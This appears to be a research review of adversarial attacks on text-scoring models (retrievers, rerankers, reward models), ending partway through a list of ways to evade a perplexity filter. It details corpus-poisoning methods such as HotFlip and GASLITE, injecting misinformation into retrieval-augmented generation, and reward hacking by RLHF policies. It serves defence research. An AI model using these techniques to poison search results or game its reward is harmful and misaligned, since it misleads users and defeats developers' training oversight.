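# Adversarial robustness of text-scoring models: dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models

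## How text-scoring models work and what counts as fooling one

A text-scoring model assigns a piece of text a single number, which other software uses to rank texts or choose between them. Two kinds, dense retrievers and rerankers, are widely used in search to score how relevant a passage is to a query. A third kind, the reward model, scores how well a language model has responded to a prompt, and developers use its scores to train language models.

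Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to work properly on input that someone has deliberately manipulated. For a text-scoring model, the relevant failure is giving a high score to a text that doesn't deserve it, such as ranking an advertisement at the top of the search results or rewarding a poor answer more than a good one. Researchers have mostly studied this problem separately for search and for reward models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used largely the same attacks and training methods on dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models. Their paper, which this report calls the unified study, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

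### Dense retrievers

All three kinds of model are transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector or embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others. The three kinds differ in how much text they process at once and how they produce a score.

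A dense retriever has to search millions of passages in a fraction of a second, which rules out running a neural network over every passage each time a query arrives. The way round this is to process queries and passages separately. E5, the retriever that Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), is a typical design. The same encoder handles both kinds of text, with the prefix "query:" or "passage:" to mark which is which. Averaging the token vectors from the last layer gives one vector for the whole text, 768 numbers long in the base-sized version. The relevance score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector **q** and the passage vector **p**:

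$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the search system can compute all the passage vectors in advance and store them in an index. When a query comes in, the system encodes only the query and returns the *k* passages whose vectors are closest to the query's vector.

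This speed requires one vector, computed before any query arrives, to represent everything in the passage. Relying on one vector also gives an attacker the simple goal of finding any text whose vector points in the same direction as the query's.

### Rerankers

A reranker reads the query and one passage as a single input, so every token of the query can interact with every token of the passage. A final linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the network's output vector to produce one number. Reading the two texts together captures finer interactions, but each query–passage pair needs its own full pass through the network, and nothing can be stored in advance (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

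Search systems therefore use the retriever to pick a short list of passages, then the reranker to put the list in a better order. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), this improves search quality without slowing the search much. The list often contains a hundred passages, as in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) and the work of Tamber and colleagues. A manipulated passage has to fool both models to reach the top of the results, though it may do plenty of harm by fooling only the retriever.

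Some rerankers compute the score from the language model's normal output instead of adding a linear layer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, framed relevance as a yes-or-no question and computed the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Tamber and colleagues replaced the output layer with a new linear one. Their input template asks "How relevant is the following document to the query?" and then supplies both texts.

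### Reward models

A reward model takes in a whole conversation, including the user's prompt and the language model's response, in the underlying language model's chat format. It returns one number for the quality of the response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that score higher. In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes several responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data.

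A reward model stands in for the people who would otherwise have to read every response. Some tasks don't need one, because a program can check the answer directly, as with a mathematics problem. But nobody can write a program that checks whether a story is engaging, an example that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to explain why human preferences still matter in training.

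Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, distinguish three kinds of reward model: those that output a score directly, "generative" ones that write out a judgement in words, and "implicit" ones, where the reward comes from comparing a language model before and after preference training. The reward models in the unified study output a score directly.

### The loss they share

During training, a loss function measures how far a model's output is from the desired output, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. All three kinds of model can use the same one, softmax cross-entropy. For search, Tamber and colleagues gave the model a query, one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. With $s^+$ for the relevant passage's score and $s_1^-,\dots,s_7^-$ for the others, the loss is

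$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

The fraction is in effect the probability that the model assigns to the relevant passage out of the eight. The loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences between scores affect the probabilities. It was 0.01 for the retriever.

A reward model learns from pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. With only two candidates, and no temperature, the formula shrinks to

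$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In this model, the probability that people prefer one response over another depends on the gap between their underlying scores.

A small change in cosine can reverse a ranking. Suppose a retriever gives the relevant passage a cosine of 0.80 and an irrelevant one 0.78. Dividing by 0.01 turns these into 80 and 78, and the relevant passage gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. (With seven irrelevant passages at 0.78 instead of one, it would get 0.51.) If an attacker edits the irrelevant passage and raises its cosine by 0.03, to 0.81, that passage ranks first and the relevant passage's probability drops to 0.27.

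These numbers are realistic. According to the Hugging Face model card for *E5-large*, a larger version of the retriever, its cosines mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0 because of the low temperature. A gap of two hundredths is enough for a confident prediction, so training does little to push the scores further apart. The card is also correct that only the relative order matters for search, but with scores this close together, an attacker can move a text up many places by changing its score very slightly.

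The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of texts in the training data. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would therefore leave it unchanged. If the training data contain only ordinary passages and responses, the model will still score a passage with half its words scrambled, or a good answer with an advertisement stuck on the end, but the loss doesn't directly constrain those scores.

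### Two kinds of attacker

The more familiar threat is an outsider who can write text that ends up in a search collection, such as a web page, a product listing or an edit to a wiki. Corpus poisoning means adding passages to a collection so that the search system returns them for chosen queries. The attacker may want to spread advertising, misinformation or malicious content. Such attacks matter more with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on the retrieved passages. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that builds each passage in two parts. One part gets the retriever to return the passage, and the other steers the language model towards a false answer.

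The other attacker is the language model being trained in RLHF, known as the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If some kind of bad response happens to score high, the policy will tend to drift towards it. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. Tamber and colleagues therefore describe the policy as an adversary, which is accurate as long as the word doesn't imply malice, since the pressure comes from the optimisation.

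Outsiders and policies differ in ways that make it risky to reason from one to the other. An outsider usually wants one particular text to rank highly for particular queries and may get few chances to check its rank. A policy has no particular text to promote, but it gets a score for every response it writes throughout a training run. An outsider can also submit gibberish, whereas a policy usually starts out writing fluent text and its training typically includes a penalty for moving too far from its initial behavior.

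In the scheme Tran and colleagues use, a threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The main distinction in knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the score. A black-box attacker has neither and must work from outputs such as scores or rankings, or from guesses about what the model scores highly. Some attacks assume intermediate access, for instance to a service that returns embeddings. A policy in RLHF counts as a black-box attacker with an enormous number of tries, since standard training algorithms use the reward but not its gradient.

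White-box access can be realistic because developers publish many strong retrievers and rerankers, including Zhang and colleagues', for anyone to download. An attacker who knows which public model a search system runs has white-box access to that model.

### Failure as a ranking error

Tamber and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one, or a rejected response outscores a chosen one. They regard this as the main advantage of studying scoring models. When a language model writes free text, the range of undesirable outputs has no clear limit, so researchers have to decide what counts as harmful and then have a human or automatic judge assess each output. Many avoid this by counting an attack as successful only if the model produces a specific target sentence, which misses every other undesirable output. With a scoring model, the texts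 are labelled before the attack begins, so researchers only have to compare two scores, whether the text is dangerous or merely useless.

The exact criterion varies with the attack:

- When the attacker changes words or characters, the starting point is an irrelevant passage or a rejected response. The edited passage must rank first among all the candidates; the edited response must outscore the chosen one.
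- When the attacker inserts the query into an irrelevant passage, the passage must again rank first.
- When the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a chosen response, any rise in the score counts as success.

Some of these criteria are stricter than others. Under one, a passage that rises from a low rank to second place counts as a failed attack, although a language model given the top five passages would still receive it. Under another, adding a stray sentence to a relevant passage counts as a success even if the score rises only slightly and the passage overtakes nothing. Attacks judged by different criteria can therefore have the same success rate but do different amounts of damage.

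Labels can also become unreliable when a text is heavily edited, because the annotator judged only the original. In one of the unified study's examples, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 128 word replacements, the passage ranks first, but it now ends with a garbled warning about coffee users losing consciousness. It is still a bad answer, but it is slightly less irrelevant than the original, so the case for calling its high score an error is a little weaker.

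### What the experiments measure

Effectiveness is how well a model does its job on clean inputs, meaning inputs nobody has manipulated. The usual measure for search is NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each passage contributes its relevance grade divided by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, so a passage of grade 3 adds 3 in first place and 1.5 in third. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. The measure for reward models is preference accuracy. The original *RewardBench* (2024) compares one chosen response with one rejected response and counts how often the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gets 50%.

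The attack success rate, a measure of robustness, is the share of attempts that meet the attack's criterion. It depends heavily on the attack budget, meaning how many edits and candidate texts the attacker may try. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of editing, which is eventually enough to fool most models. For edit-based attacks, they therefore also report the average number of edits needed. An attempt that never succeeds counts as 512 in this average, so for the more robust models the average is a lower bound on the number of edits needed.

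They also report the loss on held-out data, computed without adversarial terms. It shows whether training for robustness has made the model better or worse at its original task, and it can detect changes too small to show in a benchmark score.

### The models and data of the unified study

Tamber and colleagues made each scoring model by further training a public, pre-trained model for its role. They compared every adversarially trained version with a base model, which was the same model trained on the same data with only the ordinary loss.

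| Role | Starting model | Parameters | Base model on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | E5-base (unsupervised), built on BERT-base | 110 million | 57.0 (NDCG@10, mean of 12 test sets) |
| Reranker | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 61.5 (same measure) |
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | 63.3 (accuracy, mean of 2 benchmarks) |
| Reward model for RLHF | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 66.9 (same measure) |

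The robustness tests on reward models use the 3B version, while the experiments that go on to train a language model use the 8B version.

These models are small because repeating every attack on every model at several training strengths takes a lot of computing. The reward models also score below the best of their size. On RewardBench 2, the 3B and 8B base models score 65.3 and 70.3, while the top entry in the table Malik and colleagues published in 2025, also an 8B model, scores 84.1.

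**Search training data.** The unified study trained its retriever and reranker on four parts of the RLHN collection: MS MARCO, a large set of real web queries; the question sets HotpotQA and Natural Questions; and the fact-checking set FEVER. RLHN comes from *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which corrects wrong labels in standard search data. MS MARCO's annotators marked only a few relevant passages per query, and later users treated nearly everything else as irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues used a cheap language model to flag suspect labels and a stronger one to confirm them, and found that more than half of the MS MARCO training examples contained at least one passage wrongly labeled irrelevant. RLHN relabels those passages as relevant. This matters for adversarial work because training a model to give "irrelevant" passages low scores does harm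 if many of them are relevant.

**Preference data.** The reward models were trained on two datasets. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons, each rated by three to five human annotators on a scale from slightly better to much better. Tamber and colleagues weighted each pair in the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Version 0.2 of the Skywork collection has roughly 80,000 pairs, most of them not labeled by people, and all were given a weight of 2. In the first version, about 59,500 of the 82,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which language models wrote the responses and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, ranked them. The new models could therefore inherit any blind spots in ArmoRM. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports that version 0.2 removed pairs that overlapped with the original RewardBench.

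**Search tests.** The attacks on search models use the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Because a person judged the irrelevant passages to be irrelevant, these tests avoid the fault in the training data. The retriever ranks all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, and the reranker reorders the base retriever's top 100. For each query, the edit-based attacks start from three passages of grade 0. Effectiveness is the average over the two TREC sets and ten parts of BEIR, a benchmark that ranges from financial questions to COVID-19 research. Three of the ten, FEVER, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, match sources in the training data, so the average only partly measures performance on unfamiliar material.

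**Reward-model tests.** RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one chosen response and three rejected ones, and a model gets credit only if it scores the chosen response highest, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. Effectiveness is a model's average score on this benchmark and the human-preference part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which tests agreement with people's choices between two responses.

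The attacks on reward models use only 100 of the RewardBench 2 prompts. Tamber and colleagues first removed every prompt on which any of the tested models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, which is reasonable because an attack cannot reverse an order that is already wrong. They then drew 100 of the remaining prompts at random and used the same 100 for every model. With a base model that scores 65.3 on the benchmark, the filter must have removed about a third of the prompts, quite possibly more. The remaining prompts are easier, and the chosen response probably leads by a wider margin on them, so the same attacks would presumably need fewer edits on an average prompt. The sample is also small. Each prompt has three rejected responses, which gives 300 attempts for each edit-based attack, so a difference of one percentage point between two reward models is only three responses.

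## Attacks that change words and tokens

The most studied way to fool a text-scoring model is to change small pieces of an existing text until its score is high enough. Choosing the changes is the hard part. BERT-style retrievers have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a 50-token passage allows roughly 1.5 million single-token replacements. Trying them all would mean running the model 1.5 million times to make one edit. These attacks differ mainly in how they narrow the choice.

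### A HotFlip step

Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers. It uses the model's gradient to guess which replacements are worth trying. The attacker picks one position in the text, where the current token has embedding $e$, and computes the gradient $g$ of the score $s$ with respect to $e$. This gradient is a vector as long as the embedding, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For another token with embedding $e'$, the estimated score after a swap is

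$$s(e') \approx s(e) + (e'-e)\cdot g$$

Since $s(e)$ and $e\cdot g$ are the same for every candidate, the attacker only has to rank tokens by $e'\cdot g$. Multiplying the model's embedding table by $g$ computes this product for the whole vocabulary at once.

A toy retriever shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has three-dimensional embeddings and no layers, so that it simply averages a passage's token embeddings and takes the cosine with the query vector. The query is about caffeine and has the vector $q=(1,0,0)$. The passage has two tokens, "trees" at $(1,3,1)$ and "grow" at $(1,1,3)$. Their average is $m=(1,2,2)$, which has length 3, so the score is $1/3$, or 0.333. The gradient at "grow" is

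$$g=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q}{\|m\|}-\frac{(q\cdot m)\,m}{\|m\|^3}\right)=\frac{(4,-1,-1)}{27}\approx(0.148,\,-0.037,\,-0.037)$$

The factor of one half is there because "grow" makes up half of the average. With these numbers, $e\cdot g$ is 0, so each candidate's dot product with $g$ equals its predicted rise in score.

| Replacement for "grow" | Embedding | Predicted rise | Predicted score | Actual score |
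|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug | (4, 1, 4) | 0.407 | 0.741 | 0.615 |
| coffee | (3, 1, 1) | 0.370 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| the | (1, 1, 1) | 0.074 | 0.407 | 0.408 |
| leaf | (0, 2, 1) | −0.111 | 0.222 | 0.183 |

The gradient ranks "drug" first, but "coffee" gives the higher score. A gradient describes the effect of a very small movement, while swapping tokens is a jump, so the estimate gets worse for tokens further from the original. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to choose a shortlist, then runs the model on each shortlisted text and keeps the one with the best real score. The procedure is the same in a real transformer, except that the gradient has to pass back through every layer. HotFlip is a white-box attack because it needs the model's parameters.

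### Proposing edits without a gradient

Tamber and colleagues also tested two ways of proposing edits that don't use the scoring model's parameters. Rudimentary manipulations randomly insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. MLM swaps use a masked language model (here ModernBERT-large), which fills blanks in a text with plausible words. The attacker blanks out a word and takes the model's suggestions as candidate replacements. These fit the surrounding text, so the result tends to be much more readable than HotFlip's output, although it may no longer make much sense after a hundred swaps.

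Another option is to allow only synonym substitutions, as the black-box attack PRADA does (Wu et al., 2023). Black-box attacks commonly train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and use its gradients in place of the target's. According to Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, PRADA uses the size of the gradient to find the tokens that matter most to the score, then swaps them for synonyms. The synonyms come from word vectors adjusted to bring words of similar meaning closer together.

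If a surrogate model imitates its target poorly, attacks built on it fail and the target looks safer than it is. Partly for this reason, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) did not use surrogates in their black-box tests in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*.

These methods only suggest edits, and the attacker still has to choose among them. Tamber and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at once. Each step starts with 16 versions (the beams), makes 16 variants of each, and scores all 256. The best 16 go on to the next step, and up to eight can be unchanged versions from the step before. The search stops when the text meets the attack's goal or after 512 steps.

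A complete run can therefore take 131,072 evaluations of the model. Against the study's base retriever, rudimentary manipulations took about 63 steps on average, or some 16,000 evaluations. Rudimentary manipulations and MLM swaps are black-box attacks in the sense that they don't need access to the model's parameters, but in this form they need an exact score for every variant, so an outsider who sees only a list of search results could not run them.

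### Poisoning a search collection

Most early attacks on search edited one passage to raise its rank for one query. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried the harder task of writing a few passages that a retriever would return for many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen.

Zhong and colleagues grouped a sample of real queries by similarity, using the retriever's own query vectors, and built one adversarial passage for each group. They started from a random 50-token passage in the collection and changed it over 5,000 HotFlip steps. At each step, they picked a random position, averaged the gradient over a batch of 64 queries, and ran the model on the 100 most promising replacements. They then added the adversarial passages to the collection and counted how many held-out queries had at least one of them in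 the top 20 results.

On Contriever, a retriever pre-trained without labelled examples, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test queries from Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million passages. On DPR, which learns from pairs of questions and relevant passages, a single passage never reached the top 20. Each cell of the table gives the 2023 result first, then the one Li and colleagues got in 2025 by rerunning the original code. Their figures for 1 and 10 passages are averages over five runs, while those for 50 passages come from a single run.

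| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

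The pattern held up, with one large exception. For the fine-tuned Contriever, the new success rate with one passage was 48.4%, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original, but one typo wouldn't explain why the new rates for 10 and 50 passages are also much higher. The fine-tuned model is probably much more vulnerable than reported in 2023.

DPR is harder to attack but still vulnerable. When Zhong and colleagues added 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, every retriever in the table returned at least one of them for half or more of the test queries.

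Adversarial passages can also work on subjects they weren't optimised for. Zhong and colleagues optimised fifty passages against the Contriever retriever using queries from Natural Questions. These passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries in a collection of financial questions and 76.1% in a collection of scientific papers. Overlap between the training and test queries doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers added, for each test query, only the passage that worked best on the most similar training query, success on the scientific papers dropped to 25.2%, so much of the effect came from passages meant for other queries.

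Adversarial passages almost never worked on retrievers other than the one they were written for. Passages written for one version of Contriever succeeded on less than 0.5% of queries for the other version, and on none for unrelated retrievers. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested passages written for each of seven retrievers on the other six, and most success rates were 0.0%. An attacker therefore has to know which model a search system uses, although that may not be hard to find out when the model is public.

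Zhong and colleagues also attacked BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and has no learned vectors. The best attack passage for a group of questions was the word "what" repeated fifty times, and it didn't fool BM25 on any test query. The passages written for Contriever didn't work on BM25 either. These results only cover passages meant to rank for many queries at once. A page that repeats the words of one particular query can still rank well for that query under BM25.

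Fifty tokens of gibberish at the top of the search results would annoy readers but not misinform them. To test a more harmful attack, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence claiming that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and optimised only the rest. The attack's success rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. With ten passages, a user would still see the claim after two or three searches.

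**Cost and knowledge.** The original attack took about four hours of computing on one graphics processor per passage, mostly because it worked out a gradient for every query in the batch. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 15 minutes, largely by replacing the batch with its average vector $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$. For a retriever that scores by dot product this loses nothing, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average:

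$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\mathbf{q}\in Q}\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

They also tested an attacker who knows no queries and instead targets the average vector of a group of passages. In two small collections, they added adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage in the smaller and six in the larger. These passages reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever, but DPR and a newer retriever, Dragon+, were barely affected.

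### GASLITE

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built a stronger attack to find out which. GASLITE keeps HotFlip's gradient shortlist and changes three things:

- Each round replaces tokens at several positions instead of one.
- The gradient is an average over many slightly altered copies of the text, so the estimate depends less on the exact starting point.
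- The search throws out token sequences that would come back different after someone writes them out as text and the retriever splits that text into tokens again.

The last change matters because an attacker can only publish text, which the retriever must then tokenize again. Two tokens the search placed side by side may merge into another token when the retriever tokenizes the text. Ben-Tov and Sharif required real text in their tests, and they say this merging is the main reason Zhong and colleagues' method did worse there. Leaving out any one of the three changes lowered GASLITE's success by 5–16%.

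One study tested nine retrievers on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Every adversarial passage began with a fixed message, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The attack's success depended mostly on how wide a range of queries it had to cover.

For a single known query, GASLITE's passage always ranked first on all nine retrievers. On E5, the family that the unified study's retriever comes from, passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method ranked first for only a third of queries. When the target was a concept, such as Harry Potter, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of unseen queries about it on six of the nine retrievers. When queries could be about any subject, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5–20% of queries on most models. However, someone selling a product or smearing a public figure usually cares about one subject, which is the easier case.

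In one simulation, an attacker promoted an invented phone on a search system that used E5. Ten copies of an ordinary advertisement never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised passages put the phone there for 76.2% of unseen queries about buying a phone. The iPhone, whose keywords appear in about 115,000 passages, reached the top ten about as often.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also estimated how much room there was for improvement. They measured how well texts would rank if a perfect search always found one whose vector exactly matched the average query in its group. GASLITE achieved most of that success in the concept tests. It falls short there mainly because one vector cannot be close to every query, rather than because the right words are hard to find.

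### Retrievers built on large language models

Many of the best retrievers are now built on large language models with billions of parameters instead of small BERT-style encoders. In 2026 Li and colleagues ran the faster version of the HotFlip attack on six of these larger retrievers and two encoder-only models. The table shows the share of test queries with an adversarial passage in the top 20 after they added 50 such passages.

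| Retriever | Type | Similarity | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (fine-tuned) | encoder | dot product | 94.8 | 89.3 |
| BGE-M3 | encoder | cosine | 21.2 | 6.1 |
| DIVER | language model | cosine | 20.7 | 8.4 |
| Linq | language model | cosine | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| ReasonEmbed | language model | cosine | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 | language model | cosine | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| ReasonIR | language model | cosine | 3.8 | 0.1 |
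| GTE | language model | cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that retrievers built on language models resist poisoning better than encoder-only ones. The averages support this, but much of the gap is due to Contriever, which is also the only model tested that uses the dot product. BGE-M3, another encoder, resists poisoning about as well as DIVER on Natural Questions and better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed on MS MARCO. With only two encoders in the comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of architecture from that of the similarity measure.

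They also call white-box HotFlip an upper bound on attack effectiveness, which is too strong. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE against a small version of the Qwen3 retriever. It reached the top ten for every known query, and in the concept tests the model was about as vulnerable as the older models were on average. The two experiments used different model sizes and targets, so they don't contradict each other. But a result of exactly zero, like GTE's, may be due as much to the attack as to the model.

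### The unified study's base models

Tamber and colleagues tested all three kinds of edit on a retriever, a reranker and a reward model before any adversarial training. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the average number of steps.

| Base model | Rudimentary | HotFlip swaps | MLM swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (110M) | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Reranker (0.6B) | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
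| Reward model (3B) | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |

Nearly every attempt succeeds, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Each failure counts as 512 steps, so a few failures can change the averages a lot (one table caption instead describes the figures as averages over successful attacks). About 6% of rudimentary attacks on the reranker failed, and these account for roughly 30 of the 122 steps in its average. The successful ones took about 98 steps on average.

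The retriever is the easiest to fool. On average, sixteen token swaps lift an irrelevant passage above all 8.8 million others. The reranker takes nearly four times as many swaps, although its passage only has to beat a hundred candidates. This fits the idea that processing the query and passage together makes a model harder to fool, but the reranker is also over five times larger, and the study doesn't separate the effect of size from that of joint processing.

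Knowing the reward model's gradient hardly helps the attacker. Assuming failures count as 512 steps, successful HotFlip attacks took about 73 steps and successful random edits about 68, while MLM swaps took only 48.6 even with failures included. Plausible words may be better candidates against a model that has learned to judge fluent answers, or the gradient may be a poor guide when the nearest real token is far away. Tamber and colleagues are right to warn against treating HotFlip as the standard test of robustness, because a developer who tested this reward model with HotFlip alone would overestimate how many edits it can withstand.

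The counts are better for comparing models under one attack than for comparing attacks, because a rudimentary step may change a single character, while a masked language model (MLM) swap replaces a word.

**Stronger reward models.** Tamber and colleagues also attacked three models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. The 3B version has the same starting model as their own base reward model but was much harder to fool. Random edits succeeded 57.3% of the time, with an average of 347 steps, compared with 93.3% and 97.9 steps for the base reward model. Better training data seem to improve robustness even when they aren't designed for it. Part of the gain may come from a wider gap between the scores of good and bad answers, which means an attack has to change the score more to succeed.

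Robustness didn't increase steadily with size. The middle-sized model was the most robust, while random edits succeeded against 86.0% of responses for the 1B version and 84.0% for the 8B version. Among retrievers, Li and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen3 tended to be more robust. Neither pattern necessarily holds for other model families.

### Why meaningless text can score high

407 random edits are enough to make the unified study's retriever rank the passage about trees first for the caffeine query. The edits turn the second half of the passage into repeated misspellings of "natural", which no person would connect with caffeine.

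One reason is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{224}$ different 50-token passages, nearly all of them gibberish whose scores the training loss doesn't directly constrain. It isn't surprising that a few of these passages get absurdly high scores, and optimisation can find them.

Some adversarial passages read as nonsense but contain words related to their target topic. Zhong and colleagues give an example optimised for questions about basketball, which contains "rookie", "russell", "bulls" and "baskets". In ordinary writing, a passage with those words is nearly always about basketball, so a retriever can do well in training without learning to check that the words form sentences, and the attack exploits this.

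For retrievers there is also a geometric explanation, which depends on the similarity measure. The dot product of a query and a passage is

$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}=\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A passage can score higher by pointing closer to the query, or simply by having a longer vector, and length helps with every query whose vector is within 90 degrees. When Li and colleagues attacked Contriever without using any queries in 2025, the adversarial passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. On Dragon+, which withstood the attack, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable on the whole, and that the attack did better on models where it could produce longer vectors.

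Cosine similarity ignores vector length and compares only direction, so how easily a cosine model can be attacked seems to depend on how evenly it spreads its vectors. In some models, including E5, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy, and even unrelated texts get a high cosine. In the GASLITE experiments, the fixed message alone had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated queries on E5, but only 0.016 on the retriever MiniLM. If all the queries lie in a narrow cone, a single passage in the middle can be close to many of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the more anisotropic cosine models were easier to attack.

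They studied only a few such models and did not establish whether crowding causes the vulnerability. In the 2026 tests, Li and colleagues found that the average cosine between texts helps predict how badly small changes to a query's wording disrupt a retriever. But training a model to spread its vectors more evenly did not consistently make it more robust, which gives some reason to doubt that crowding is the cause. Crowding seems useful as a warning sign, but developers probably can't solve the problem by reducing it.

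This geometry doesn't apply directly to rerankers and reward models, which don't compare two separate vectors. The enormous number of unconstrained inputs and the reliance on telltale words are still plausible explanations for their vulnerability.

### Filtering out adversarial passages

A search operator can try to catch adversarial passages without retraining the retriever. HotFlip produces gibberish, so an obvious check is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Zhong and colleagues found that perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their adversarial passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

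For dot-product retrievers, the operator can also limit the length of passage vectors. Zhong and colleagues shortened every vector longer than a set maximum. With a maximum of 1.75, the success rate of 50 adversarial passages on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Ordinary retrieval accuracy, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20, also fell, from 56.7% to 53.4%. Making all vectors the same length, which is equivalent to using cosine similarity, reduced the attack's success rate to zero and accuracy to 49.8%.

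That zero shows that passages optimised for one scoring rule stop working under another. Cosine retrievers are still not safe, because GASLITE's passages rank first on them for any known query. A fair test of a defence lets the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran tests of this kind. They set each filter just loose enough to let through every genuine passage, and then changed GASLITE to get past it. Against the perplexity filter on E5, they tried three changes:

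- adding GPT-2's perplexity to the quantity that the search optimises;
- choosing replacements only from the 1% of tokens that GPT-2 rates most likely at that point;
- cutting the optimised part from 100 tokens to 10.

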